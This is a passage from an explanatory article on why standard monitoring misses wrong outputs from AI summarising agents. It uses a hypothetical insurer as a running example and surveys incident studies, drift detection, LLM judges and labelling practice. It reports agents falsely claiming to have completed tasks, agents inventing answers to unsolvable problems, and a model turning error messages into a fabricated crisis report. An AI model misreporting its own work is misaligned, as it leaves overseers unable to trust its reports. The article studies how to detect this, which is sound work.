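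Wu included all 22 incidents between 9 April and 2 June 2026 that met three conditions: the incident reached the live system, something was wrong for a time while all automatic indicators showed normal operation, and Wu had fully analyzed the causes. Wu sorted the incidents by how the error escaped notice rather than by program, because the same mechanism kept turning up in unrelated programs.

| Mechanism | Incidents | Example |
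|---|---|---|
| The computer or operating system behaves unexpectedly | 1 | A safeguard relied on a command that the development machine had and the live machine lacked |
| The design rests on a wrong assumption | 4 | A program looked for a file in three places, found it in none, and ran without its filter for five days |
| A program discards an error or strips out its cause | 5 | A digest failed two days running with a message that omitted the real cause, a used-up quota |
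| The system turns an error into false content | 4 | A digest reported a crisis that had not happened |
| Somebody omits a step, or a diagnostic tool is itself blocked | 8 | Three separate alarms failed during a nine-hour outage |

Only the four incidents in the fourth class necessarily exposed a reader to false content. In many of the others, a message was missing, late or badly formatted. The study therefore helps explain how faults stay hidden, but it doesn't estimate how often an agent's summaries contain a material error.

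Wu and Claude classified the incidents without outside annotators. Claude also helped build the system and write the incident analyses, and it drafted the paper. Wu has published the analyses, so others can check them, but the counts come from one system run in one way.

### From an error page to a "platform crisis"

One of the four fabrications began with a single bad character. Every night a job goes through about 290 of the user's notes in two stages. A language model first extracts points of interest from batches of notes, and a second call to a model then looks for connections between those points. On the night in question, the following happened:

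1. Text collected from the web contained half of a two-part character code. The program that was writing a request to the model stopped when it reached this character, and the request went out incomplete.
2. The receiving program rejected it with HTTP error 400, the standard code for a malformed request.
3. A logging function printed the error message. It used the output channel reserved for results, although there is a separate channel for errors.
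4. The script that was waiting for the model's points of interest took the message for one and stored it. Its store filled up with lines reading "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
5. The second call passed these lines to a model and asked for connections across fields. The model wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", named after a website where developers share AI models, and the system sent it to the user as an ordinary digest.

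Wu's explanation is that platform trouble is the most likely story to fit a collection of error codes. This is a guess about the model, but the path of the error message is well documented. The most important of Wu's several repairs was a single redirection that sent the logging function's messages to the error channel.

Wu calls such a failure *fail-plausible* because the system turns an internal error into coherent output that fits the context but is false. This goes further than a gray failure because the reader also receives a convincing false report. Something similar could happen at the insurer if the policy database timed out and the message "service suspended, try later" appeared in place of the policy details. The agent might then write that the customer's cover was suspended.

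The other three cases led to the same result in different ways. In one, an automatic alert remained in the chat history, and when the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model replied with instructions for changing the computer's security settings. In another, the system added an accurate but unlabelled list of the day's research papers to a prompt. The model inferred that the user's project must have released a new version, and it announced the release. An insurer runs the same risk if it adds a customer's earlier claims to the agent's input without labelling them as earlier, because the agent may put last year's damage in this year's note.

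In the remaining case, a backup script produced the false content without a model. When the model for a weekly review gave no answer, the script sent out leftover headings as if they were the review and recorded that the model had done the work. Wu argues that in all four cases the model behaved as expected from its training and the surrounding system was at fault. The argument is strongest for the error page. It is weaker for the list of research papers, because a more cautious model might not have announced a release.

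### How long the failures lasted and who found them

Wu reports silences of between 13 hours and 60 days, although the table includes a nine-hour outage. The 13-hour case began when the agent wrote "task complete" in a file that, unknown to it, controlled part of the system. After that, the user got an empty reply to every message. In the 60-day case, the operating system was blocking a backup. For part of that time Wu knew about the problem and was looking for its cause, testing and rejecting six explanations over several weeks. The search took so long partly because the operating system was also blocking the diagnostic tools. They returned empty results, which the diagnostic scripts recorded as normal.

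According to Wu, how long a failure lasted depended on its mechanism, not on how complicated the code was. Mistakes inside a program were soon found. The failures that lasted for weeks arose between programs, or from differences between what the owner had configured and what was actually running, which no test covered. The longest duration is unknown because the study could not include failures that nobody had found by 2 June.

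A person reading the output found about 70% of the failures, for instance by noticing that a digest seemed shallow or that yesterday's analysis had not arrived. Unit tests found almost none. Wu points out that this is partly a selection effect, since a fault caught by a test would never have become a silent incident. The 70% is approximate, and Wu suggests that it may reflect an unusually attentive operator. It probably also reflects how much this reader knew. The owner of a project knows whether it has just released a new version, but a claims handler who did not hear the call cannot recognise a wrong date of discovery. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a later attempt to automate part of this reading, by which time the collection had grown to 24 incidents.

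Wu also reviewed whether the checks in place before each of the first 15 incidents could have caught it. They could have fully caught none and given partial warning of two (13%). In 12 cases, the checks missed the fault because nobody had thought of that type of problem. The checks Wu added afterwards would fully or largely block a repeat in 13 cases (87%).

The 0% is also partly a result of selection, because the study includes only incidents that got past the checks. The 87% is based on the operators' own judgement of their repairs, though they also tested the new checks by breaking the system on purpose. The scope of a repair mattered. Wu fixed a missing line of code in one program, and two days later an automatic tool introduced the same mistake into eight others. After Wu added a scan of the entire code base for that mistake, it did not recur before the study ended. The insurer could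 correct the 30-day limit everywhere the agent reads it and still have the same problem when another rule changes, unless something compares all the agent's rules with the current rulebook.

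## Why generic monitoring does not register the errors

The day after the insurer shortens its notification limit, the agent writes 1,000 notes as usual, but 40 are wrong instead of 20. The engineers monitor what most companies monitor: status codes, response times, format checks, statistics on the calls, complaints and a judge's quality scores. All of these can remain unchanged, each for a different reason.

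### What the usual signals catch

The same signals do reveal many other failures, and the insurer would be worse off without them.

| Signal | A failure it would reveal at the insurer |
|---|---|
| Status codes | The policy database is down and returns errors |
| Response times | The model's supplier is overloaded, and notes take ten minutes instead of one |
| Format checks | A note reaches the payment system without a policy number |
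| Statistics on the calls | After a fault in the phone system, half the transcripts are empty |
| Complaints | A wrong date leads to a refusal, and the policyholder objects |
| General judge scores | A new model writes notes that contradict the calls |

Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, sorted 36 publicly documented failures of AI systems by how people discovered them. Nineteen (53%) were silent, meaning that no alert fired and somebody found the problem through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. None of the four infrastructure failures was silent, and their median detection time was two hours. Bajaj counts faults in a company's own evaluation methods as silent by definition. Without those five cases, the silent share is 14 of 31 (45%). The incidents also come largely from court documents, regulatory filings, company postmortems and the press, where a minor fault that an alert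 caught within minutes would rarely appear.

### Status codes, response times and formats

Error rates and latency don't measure whether a response is correct, and some systems even keep both low by giving worse answers. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) describes a service that had to reach each decision within 100 to 150 milliseconds. When its data sources slowed down under heavy load, a timeout sent requests down a simpler path that skipped some of the data. Responses still arrived on time and few returned errors, but the decisions became more generic and were sometimes wrong.

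In another of Pandey's examples, a service that supplied customer profiles occasionally timed out, and the system filled the gaps with stored or default values. The next program treated those values as complete and wrongly approved some requests, while the logs showed no failures. Engineers could find both problems only by comparing spikes in latency with changes in the decisions. Latency can therefore help locate a fault, provided somebody also measures the quality of the output. Pandey presents these cases as observations from very large production systems, but gives no data that others could check.

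A format check, or schema check, tests whether an output has all the required fields and whether each contains a permitted kind of value. It catches outputs whose analysis is reasonable but whose format the next program cannot use, which *AlphaEval* (2026), a benchmark built on companies' production tasks, lists among its main types of failure. But it accepts 13 May in place of 3 May, because both are valid dates, and it accepts "notified in time: yes" whatever the time limit is.

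In the same benchmark, agents wrote finance reports that put a market's size at $50 billion in one section and $80 billion two pages later. Both figures had the right form, and each paragraph was plausible by itself. When a purchasing problem had no solution because its conditions conflicted, the agents invented one in most of their responses instead of saying so. An invented solution can fill every required field, so it can pass a check that an honest "no solution exists" might fail.

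Checking each step separately does not help if an early step goes wrong. Pandey describes a program that matched a client to someone else's nearly identical record. Later steps fetched the wrong client's profile and applied the risk rules to it. Each step passed its own validation, and the error took several days to detect. The insurer's agent could likewise confuse two customers who share a name and write an internally consistent note about the wrong policy.

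### The agent's report of its own success

Many agents end a task by reporting whether they completed it. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studies *false success*, in which an agent claims to have completed a task but the system's records show that it has not. For example, an airline's agent tells a customer that it has changed a booking and refunded $686, but the database contains no such change.

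Advani analysed 9,876 recorded runs from tau2-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service at an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. After each run, a program compares the database with what the task required. The agents claimed success in 616 (36%) of the 1,730 runs they failed. This share was between 45% and 48% for the airline and the shop but only 3% for the telecoms company, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Such checks may discourage false claims, although the telecoms tasks also differed in other ways.

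A further 1,879 failed runs came from AppWorld, a benchmark in which coding agents handle email, payments and shopping. The agent recorded a success in 1,425 of them (76%). Advani had to leave out two of the four agent designs because they recorded a success whenever they finished, whatever the result, so a company monitoring that status would learn only that the agent had stopped.

For a summary, the agent's report is even weaker evidence that the work is correct. When an agent reports "note written", the report is true because the note exists, even if the note is wrong. A program that checked the claims system would find the note and confirm the report.

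Some monitoring tools instead use a model's confidence scores to estimate how often it is right. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, explains that this works only while the scores match the actual frequency of correct answers. If the correct answers change and the model does not, it remains as confident as before, so the estimate is usually too high.

### Statistics on the calls and the notes

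Drift detectors compare recent data with data from a reference period. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI). It divides the data into categories and compares each category's share now, *p*ᵢ, with its share in the reference period, *q*ᵢ:

PSI = Σ (*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ) × ln(*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ)

If the shares have not changed, the index is 0. According to Solozobov, financial firms typically treat a value above 0.2 as a significant shift, although this threshold is a rule of thumb with little theory behind it.

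Suppose that, before the insurer changes its rule, a week of hard frost raises water-damage claims from 10% of calls to 30%. With two categories, water damage and everything else, the index is 0.2 × ln(0.3/0.1) − 0.2 × ln(0.7/0.9), or about 0.27, which is enough to trigger an alarm. But if the extra calls are about ordinary burst pipes, the share of wrong notes stays at its usual 2%. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022), a survey of drift detectors, identifies shifts that leave performance unchanged as a source of false alarms.

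The rule change, by contrast, doubles the error rate but leaves the index at 0, because water damage still accounts for 10% of the calls. If *X* is the input and *Y* the correct output, the frost changes P(*X*), the distribution of the inputs, while the rule change affects only P(*Y*|*X*), the correct output for a given input. Researchers call this second kind of change *concept drift*.

Solozobov tested both kinds of change on about 590,000 transactions from a public fraud-detection dataset, introducing the drift artificially. A combination of monitoring measures detected the input shifts in every time window but missed the concept drift when the inputs stayed the same. A more sensitive detector would not have helped, because the data it monitored would have looked the same with and without the drift.

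Teams that monitor text often convert each document into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and track how these numbers change over time. Tracking embeddings has the same limitation, because the rule change doesn't alter the transcripts or the wording of the notes.

Drift alarms also become less reliable as slices of data get smaller. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) simulated 30-day periods of monitoring and found that the PSI raised frequent false alarms when a batch held fewer than about 200 items. The insurer's daily batch of 100 water-damage claims is well below that. A Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold to allow for repeated testing, reduced the false alarms but often made the detectors less sensitive to real shifts. After investigating many false alarms, engineers may start to ignore real ones too, such as an alarm raised when a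 storm brings calls the agent can't handle.

### Overlap with a reference summary

Older measures of summary quality compare a text with a reference summary, usually one written by a person. ROUGE measures how many words or phrases the two share, and BERTScore uses embeddings to compare their words by meaning. In the simplest version of ROUGE, the score is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both texts.

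Suppose an expert at the insurer writes this reference: "The caller found the leak on 3 May and rang on 17 June, so the claim is late."

| The agent's note | Correct? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "The caller found the leak on 3 May and rang on 17 June, so the claim is timely." | No | 94% |
| "Late claim: leak discovered 3 May, reported 17 June." | Yes | 52% |

The wrong note shares 17 of its 18 words with the reference. The correct note is shorter and uses different words, so its score is much lower.

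Live calls have no reference summary, and having an expert write one for every call would make the agent unnecessary. The insurer could instead run the agent regularly on a fixed set of old calls that already have references. But if an expert wrote those references before the rule change, the reference for this call also ends in "timely", so the wrong note matches it and scores 100%.

Pandey assessed whether ROUGE, BERTScore, standard accuracy measures and two agent and chat benchmarks would detect seven types of failure in running agents, including the fallbacks and the mistaken client match described above. ROUGE and BERTScore detected none, and no other measure detected more than two, and then only partly or after a delay. Bajaj cites this as an empirical finding, but it mostly reflects Pandey's judgment of what each measure would detect.

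Pandey's experiments cover four of the seven failures and use synthetic data. In one experiment, an agent's outputs narrow from 20 categories to 3 over five weeks while its accuracy stays between 0.86 and 0.88, a range Pandey set in advance. This illustrates how accuracy could stay level while outputs become repetitive, but it isn't evidence of how often that happens.

### Complaints

In Wu's system, a reader who knew what the output should say found about 70% of the silent failures, but whether people complain also depends on whom an error hurts. After the rule change, the errors favour the callers, and a policyholder whose late claim goes through has no reason to object. If the insurer had extended the limit from 30 days to 60 and the agent had still applied the old limit, it would have marked valid claims as late, and some of those callers would have complained. Complaints would therefore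 miss the errors that favour callers, even if they were as frequent as the errors that hurt them.

Even a justified complaint may come too late to prevent the damage. Bajaj recounts how an Air Canada chatbot told a bereaved passenger he could apply for a reduced fare retroactively. The airline had no such policy, and no part of the system checked the chatbot's answers against the actual policies. A Canadian tribunal found the airline liable. Solozobov estimates that the true outcome of an insurance claim can take months or years to become known. An insurer that relies on disputes to reveal its agent's errors could keep repeating them for most of that time.

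### General judge scores

A judge that reads the transcript together with the note comes closest to checking the content. Suppose the insurer's judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. If *p* is the material-error rate, the share of notes that the judge flags is:

flag rate = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)

Before the rule change, *p* is 2%. The judge flags 16 of the 20 wrong notes and 49 of the 980 correct ones, or 65 in total. The flag rate is 6.5%, and three quarters of the flags are false alarms. After the change, the flag rate depends on whether the judge can recognise the new error.

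| Notes flagged per day | Before the change | After, if the judge recognises the new error | After, if it sees only the transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong for the old reasons | 16 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Wrong because of the new limit | – | 16 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Correct | 49 of 980 | 48 of 960 | 48 of 960 |
| Total | 65 (6.5%) | 80 (8.0%) | 65 (6.5%) |

A judge that can detect the new error raises its flag rate from 6.5% to 8.0%. The rise is modest for a doubling of errors because most flags are false alarms, and their number hardly changes. On a single day, a manager could easily mistake the rise for chance, since the number of flags would normally vary by about eight from day to day.

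A judge that sees only the transcript, not the new rule, flags 5% of the 20 new errors, the same rate at which it flags correct notes. The overall flag rate therefore stays at 6.5% while the number of errors doubles from 20 to 40. The judge now catches only 17 of the 40 wrong notes, so its sensitivity has fallen from 80% to 42.5%, but a test on last year's reference set would still give 80%. The insurer can correct the flag rate for the judge's known mistakes, but if it uses the outdated 80%, the corrected rate would not change either.

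Looking at water damage separately helps only if the judge has the new rule. The rule would raise the number of notes it flags from 6 or 7 to between 21 and 22 of the 100 daily water damage notes.

An average score hides the errors even more than a flag rate does. If the judge rates each note from 1 to 5 and takes off a full point for each of the 20 new errors, the daily average falls by only 0.02 points. A judge that rates general qualities such as clarity or helpfulness would have no reason to take anything off, because the notes are as clear as before.

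### Judges and confident wording

Judges have other weaknesses besides missing information. Advani also tested whether they could recognise false success, and reported the results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the judge gives a randomly chosen false success a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen real success, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

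Advani tried five judge models with five different prompts on tau2-bench. The best result, 0.64, came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's closing message removed. Giving the judges the full task specification did not help. Regardless of what had happened in the run, three of the judges rated confidently worded runs 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completeness, on a scale from 0 to 1, than runs in which the agent admitted a problem. The judges included older models such as GPT-4o, and newer ones may do better.

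Simple text classifiers, which learn from labelled examples which words and word pairs are typical of false successes, did much better. They reached an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks they had not seen in training. If a person reviews the 10% of runs that each method rates most suspicious, the classifier catches 72% of the false successes and the best judge catches 13%. Half of the runs the classifier flags at that rate are false alarms. Classifiers also did worse on a new subject. When trained on the airline and tested on the shop, or the other way round, they reached only about 0.69. Adding between 50 and 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new subject raised this to around 0.8.

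On AppWorld, the classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.95 and the best judge 0.54. However, the AppWorld collection contained no completed tasks, so these scores measure how well a method separates false successes from failures that the agent admitted. Advani asked the judges whether the agent had completed its task, and the correct answer was "no" in every case. A judge that always gave that answer with equal confidence would score 0.5. The 0.54 is therefore a poor measure of the judges' ability, and the 0.95 does not show that the classifiers can tell a false success from a real one.

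Both benchmarks use tasks with a definite result that a program can look up, such as a booking or a payment. No database records whether a summary is right, so the study cannot show how often summaries are wrong or how well a judge would catch the errors. It does suggest that confident wording could sway a judge that reads claims notes. The classifiers are unlikely to help with the insurer's new error, because they rely on differences in wording or in the sequence of the agent's actions, and the agent produces a wrong "notified in time" with the same words and steps as a correct one.

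### What companies monitor in practice

In a November 2026 review of 94 sources, Naveed and colleagues found that monitoring relies heavily on proxies such as drift measures, evaluator scores, latency and error rates, because correct answers arrive late or never. Operational performance and shifts in the inputs were among the most commonly monitored properties, while only two sources covered monitoring for concept drift. A few others may describe something similar under another name, such as compliance with company policy, but the insurer would find little guidance on its problem.

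There is also little evidence that existing tools work. Of the 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 report no formal evaluation, 24 report tests offline or under controlled conditions, and nine report an evaluation in live production. For generative AI, the category that includes summarising agents, 33 of the 50 sources are the websites of monitoring tools. These sites often cite customer numbers. Coralogix, for example, claims that more than 4,000 teams use its product, but this doesn't show how many wrong outputs the product catches.

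Many engineers are aware of the gap. About half of the 2,050 IT and engineering professionals Splunk surveyed in ten countries said that their monitoring tools were not built to monitor AI, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations*. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 85% considered visibility into hallucinations important, but only 58% said that their organisation could monitor for them effectively. In 38% of cases, the organisation had not clearly decided who was responsible for monitoring AI.

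Cisco published the results on 20 October 2026. Its subsidiary Splunk sells monitoring software and benefits if companies believe they need more of it. Even so, the 58% may be too high, because it reflects respondents' opinions of their own monitoring, not what that monitoring catches. The insurer's engineers could have answered "yes" the day after the rule change, with a working judge and a steady flag rate of 6.5%.

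## Defining a correct summary for one business

The insurer's judge missed the 20 new errors a day because nobody had given it the current definition of "notified in time". General instructions for rating summaries don't supply such definitions. Liu and colleagues, for example, asked their raters whether a summary contained the points that "a knowledgeable reader of the source would consider essential". A claims handler reads a note to make a particular decision, so somebody at the insurer has to write down what that handler needs.

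### A plausible readmission rate

The consultancy Thoughtworks describes how missing definitions led to a wrong answer on a healthcare analytics platform that let insurance analysts ask questions about claims data in plain English. A clinical reviewer asked for readmission rates since January 2024 among Medicare Advantage members with congestive heart failure. Medicare Advantage is the privately run version of Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people. The agent wrote a database query that ran successfully, and it returned a figure that looked reasonable.

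The reviewer found three mistakes. The figure included members of Original Medicare, which the government runs itself. The agent had also used an outdated list of diagnosis codes that lacked the newer ones for heart failure, and had started the period a year too early. An end-to-end evaluation, which tests the whole path from question to answer, had missed all three because the query ran and the result was plausible.

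Thoughtworks traced the failure to parts of the system owned by different teams. The stored clinical definitions were out of date, and the descriptions of the data did not distinguish the two kinds of Medicare. The wrong start date apparently came from a misreading of the request. The consultancy proposes *truth contracts*, testable statements of what must be true at one point between the request and the answer. The table shows its contract for the diagnosis codes next to an invented one for the insurer.

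| Field | Heart-failure codes | Notification limit |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The code list matches the revision that the Medicare authorities approved | The agent's limit matches the rulebook |
| Measurement | Compare the version and codes with the approved glossary | Compare the agent's rules page with the rulebook every night |
| Tolerance | No missing or retired codes | No difference |
| Owner | Clinical data team | Head of claims policy |
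| Enforcement | Block the affected data and notify the owner | Send affected claims to a handler without a verdict on timing |
| Failure code | VIEW_TERM_STALE | LIMIT_STALE |
| Dependencies | The approved revision | The current rulebook |

The insurer's contract would have exposed the old limit on the first night, before anyone read a note. But the readmission case is the consultancy Thoughtworks' own account of a single query in a project it worked on. Thoughtworks does not name the client or report how many answers were wrong before and after the change. The case shows how such an error can pass an evaluation, but it gives no evidence that truth contracts reduce errors.

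### Writing the specification

OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025), a guide for managers, recommends that a small team of technical and subject experts start by writing down the system's purpose in plain words. It also suggests reading 50 to 100 outputs from an early version and sorting the errors by type. At the insurer, the team could be a claims handler, someone from claims policy and an engineer. They might produce this specification for the claims note:

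| Line | Content |
|---|---|
| 1. Reader and decision | A claims handler, who approves the claim, refuses it or sends it to review |
| 2. Facts that must appear | Policy number; type of damage; dates of discovery and report; how long the home stood empty, if it did; earlier claims; notified in time (yes, no or unclear) |
| 3. Statements that need support | A cause of damage needs a named source. "No earlier claims" needs a successful search under the right policy number. |
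| 4. "Notified in time" | For water damage, the policyholder reports it within 30 days of discovery. This applies to claims reported from 1 June; before that, the limit was 60 days. Owner: head of claims policy. |
| 5. "Covered" | The policy was in force on the day of the damage and includes this type of damage. This applies from 1 January. Owner: head of underwriting. |
| 6. Record that settles a dispute | The call recording for the caller's statements; the policy database for cover and earlier claims; the rulebook for limits |
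| 7. Grades of error | Critical: could lead to a wrong payment or refusal. Major: could change something else the handler does. Minor: neither. |
| 8. Strata | Each type of damage; water-damage claims reported by day 30, on days 31 to 60, and later; calls about several kinds of damage |

Line 4 would expose the 30-day error. For the claim that a caller reported on 17 June, a checker counts 45 days from the discovery date of 3 May and finds that "notified in time" is wrong. Line 2 requires both dates so that a reader of the note can count the days. Under line 6, the checker uses the rulebook because the agent's own copy still has the 60-day limit. The starting date in line 4 keeps the checker from flagging a correct note about a claim reported on day 45 in May.

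A definition also needs a scope, because two departments may use the same word differently. At the insurer, "date of loss" might mean the day the pipe burst to an underwriter and the day the policyholder found the water to a claims handler. In a follow-up article, Thoughtworks gives an example of a general guideline that doesn't fit a particular service. An engineer asks an agent when to raise an alarm about a slow payment service, and the agent finds a guideline of 300 milliseconds. But this service has to consult outside banks and fraud checkers, which adds 150 to 250 milliseconds to each request. An alarm at 300 would go off constantly, and the staff would learn to ignore it. A senior engineer would know this, but nobody had written it down.

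The grades in line 7 depend on what the handler does with the note, and both critical and major errors count as material. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) used a comparable test for medical summaries in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, they classed a hallucination as significant if it could affect a patient's diagnosis or care. Grades also prevent a long checklist from hiding a serious error. A note that passes 19 of 20 checks scores 95%, even if the failed check is the one that decides the claim. The material-error rate avoids this by counting a note as wrong if it contains even one material error.

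The strata in line 8 show where errors concentrate. After the rule change, every note on a water-damage claim reported on days 31 to 60 is wrong, compared with 22% of all water-damage notes. The team could hardly have chosen that stratum in advance, but whenever the insurer changes a limit, the team can create a stratum for the cases whose outcomes differ under the old and new limits.

### Testing each line

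A criterion for a correct summary can look precise and still let errors through. *Rubricon* (2026), a method for generating scoring criteria with a language model, includes a useful test. Before adding a criterion, the model tries to construct a plausible wrong answer that would pass it and a plausible correct answer that would fail it. If it finds either, it should rewrite the criterion, drop it or give it little weight.

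People can apply the same test. "The note states whether the caller reported the damage in time" fails because a note with the wrong verdict would satisfy it. "The note mentions the 30-day limit" fails too, because a correct note on a claim from May would not mention it. A better line is "The verdict on timing follows from the two dates and the limit in force on the day of the report."

Criteria that reject correct answers can badly distort a measurement. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that the model Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce scientific results. One of the problems was a grader that expected 96.124991… and rejected 96.12. After researchers fixed the errors and ran the model in a less restrictive program, the score rose to 95%. The faulty grading explains only part of the increase, because the program changed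 too.

A team could avoid writing criteria by having a model infer them from summaries that people have already accepted or rejected. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) shows that this can loosen the criteria: a checklist derived from 46 labelled examples became more lenient about unsupported conclusions and loose wording because the annotators had accepted summaries with these flaws. A later revision tightened the checks and added three, including one for outdated plans that a summary presents as final. This cut the pass rate among summaries labelled consistent from 78.4% to 54.9%. The revised checks may have been too strict, or the annotators may have missed errors in some of those summaries.

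### Choosing notes for the reference set

Once the specification is written, the experts can label notes for the reference set. At a material-error rate of 2%, a random sample of 200 notes would include about four wrong ones, too few to measure a judge's sensitivity. The team therefore has to search for wrong notes as well as sampling at random.

Anthropic suggests starting with known bugs and users' complaints. For summaries of transcripts, OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* recommends combining real cases that users have commented on with examples from subject experts. The insurer needs both, since policyholders rarely complain about an error in their favour. An expert can take a correct note, change the verdict on timing, and add it to the set as an incorrect example. OpenAI's guide for managers also advises including cases that are rare but expensive to get wrong. For the insurer, one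 such case could be a burst pipe that floods a block of flats.

The set should also contain correct notes on difficult cases. When Anthropic tested whether Claude searched the web at the right times, it included questions that needed a search and questions that did not, because testing only the first kind could reward a model that always searches. The insurer could include claims reported on days 29, 30, 31, 45, 60 and 61, each with one correct note and one wrong note, so that a judge that flags every claim near a limit would score badly.

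The team should record how each note entered the set. It can estimate the material-error rate only from the randomly selected notes, because it chose the others for their difficulty or their errors. A fixed selection from the set can also serve as the anchor set, and daily human review will supply new cases.

### Labelling sentence by sentence

It seems quickest to have an expert read a whole note and mark it right or wrong. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, examined what happens when people label summaries in this way. In principle, one unfaithful sentence makes a summary unfaithful. If *s*ᵢ is 1 when sentence *i* is faithful and 0 when it isn't, the label of a summary with *n* sentences should be the minimum:

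min(*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ)

Annotators might instead judge by something closer to the average score, (*s*₁ + … + *s*ₙ)/*n*, and accept a text that is mostly right. In a five-sentence note with one false sentence, the minimum score is 0 but the average is 0.8.

The researchers used four public collections in which each text has a single label, faithful or unfaithful. Five openly available models judged every sentence separately. If annotators applied the strict rule and the judges were accurate enough, the labels should correlate more closely with a text's minimum sentence score than with its average. On a hand-labelled sample, the judges' error rates were between 10% and 29%, depending on the model and collection, low enough for the test. The labels correlated more closely with the average for all five judges in two collections, and for three of the five in the other two.

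Correlations are indirect evidence, so the researchers also looked for the errors directly. They reviewed up to 25 texts per collection that were labeled "faithful" but in which all five judges had flagged a sentence.

| Collection | Share of "faithful" texts with a sentence flagged by all five judges | Flagged sentences reviewed | Confirmed as unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 2% | 13 | 10 (77%) |
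| AggreFact-Other | 40% | 28 | 22 (79%) |
| DiverSumm | 7% | 10 | 5 (50%) |
| HaluEval | 14% | 27 | 24 (89%) |

In total, the review confirmed 61 of 78 flagged sentences as unfaithful. These were the most suspicious sentences, so the result doesn't measure the error rate across all the summaries that annotators had accepted. The researchers also reviewed the sentences themselves, knowing that the judges had doubted every one. Two of the collections are weak evidence about how people label summaries. AggreFact-Other consists largely of answers to questions. In HaluEval, the "faithful" texts are the original reference summaries of news articles, which often contain leftover website text, so they may have been labelled faithful without anyone reading them carefully.

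AggreFact-CNN had the smallest share of suspicious texts, and about 60% of its texts came from projects whose annotators had marked specific errors. This fits the idea that annotators miss fewer errors when they mark specific ones. But the judges also missed subtle errors in this collection, so the true share is probably above 2%.

Even with these weaknesses, the study gives the insurer good reason to have its experts label each sentence and let a program work out the note's label from those. The sentence labels also show which sentence a judge should have flagged. They do not cover omissions, so the experts also need to mark each required fact in line 2 as correct, wrong or missing.

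A sentence can contain several facts. Zhang and colleagues repeated their analysis on two collections in which people had labelled single sentences, after splitting each sentence into smaller claims. They checked ten suspicious sentences labelled "faithful" from each collection and confirmed errors in four from one and five from the other. One sentence cited resolution 20-0386 instead of 21-0386. Another stated that a city would provide land for housing, when officials had only recommended approving the terms. A single sentence in a claims note might include "discovered 3 May, reported 17 June, notified in time", so the experts should label the two dates and the verdict separately.

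*Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026), a study of meeting summaries, used this finer unit. Its annotators labeled one fact at a time yes or no and wrote a one-line reason, which later helped explain disagreements. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) added a third label for sentences that are correct only with knowledge from outside the source, and its annotators had to cite that knowledge. The insurer's experts could use the same label for "late, because the limit is 30 days" and cite line 4. The *Gray Zone* annotators spent more time searching the source for evidence than on any other part of the work, so software that highlights likely passages could save the insurer money.

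### Disagreements between experts

Anthropic considers a test case good if two experts would independently reach the same verdict. The insurer can check this by having two handlers label some of the notes separately. The percentage of matching labels is misleading when almost all notes are correct. Suppose each handler finds 4 wrong notes among 100, but only 2 of them are the same. They agree on 96 notes, although they agree on only half of the errors that each of them found. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

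κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, 0.96, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if both handlers assigned labels at random in the same proportions, which is 0.96² + 0.04², or about 0.92. Kappa is therefore about 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

The team should calculate kappa for each line of the specification, because it can vary greatly between lines. In *MAPLE* (2026), a collection of summaries of medical trials, two annotators chose the sentences in 20 articles about particular aspects of a trial. Kappa was 0.93 or higher for aspects that articles state almost word for word, such as funding and registration. It was 0.44 for the comparator, the treatment against which a trial tests a new one. Some trials of combined treatments do not clearly separate the comparator from the new treatment, so more careful annotators would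 not have solved the problem.

The insurer's experts could disagree for the same reason. Suppose a caller noticed a damp patch on 20 April, found the leak behind it on 3 May and rang on 1 June. The claim is on time if "discovery" means finding the leak (29 days before the call), but late if it means noticing the patch (42 days). The head of claims policy owns the definition and should decide, because a majority vote among handlers would not settle what the policy means. The head should then add the decision to line 4 and have the experts relabel any notes it affects.

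### Relabelling after a rule change

Labels in public test sets can go out of date within a few years. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) examined five popular collections of factual questions, released between 2017 and 2023. They selected the questions whose answers change over time and used an automatic search to find the current answers. By July 2025, between 24% and 64% of the stored answers to these questions were out of date. One collection still gave China as the most populous country, although India had overtaken it.

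Outdated reference answers penalise systems that are up to date. On 17% to 24% of the time-sensitive questions, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, gave a current answer that did not match the collection's outdated answer and was marked wrong. These figures are approximate because the search found the right answer in only about 90% of the cases that people checked. Likewise, the insurer's old labels would penalise a judge that applies the 30-day limit.

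If each label includes a reason and the line it depends on, the team can find every label that depends on line 4. In a random sample of 200 notes, only about four would concern water damage reported on days 31 to 60, so relabelling them takes little time. But a note on a claim from March, reported on day 45, was correct when the agent wrote it and remains correct under the dated definition. To test the new limit with it, an expert has to move both dates forward so that the report falls after 1 June, then change the label to "wrong". The team should also add new examples, because four notes are too few to show whether a judge has learned the new limit.

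### The smallest useful version and who maintains it

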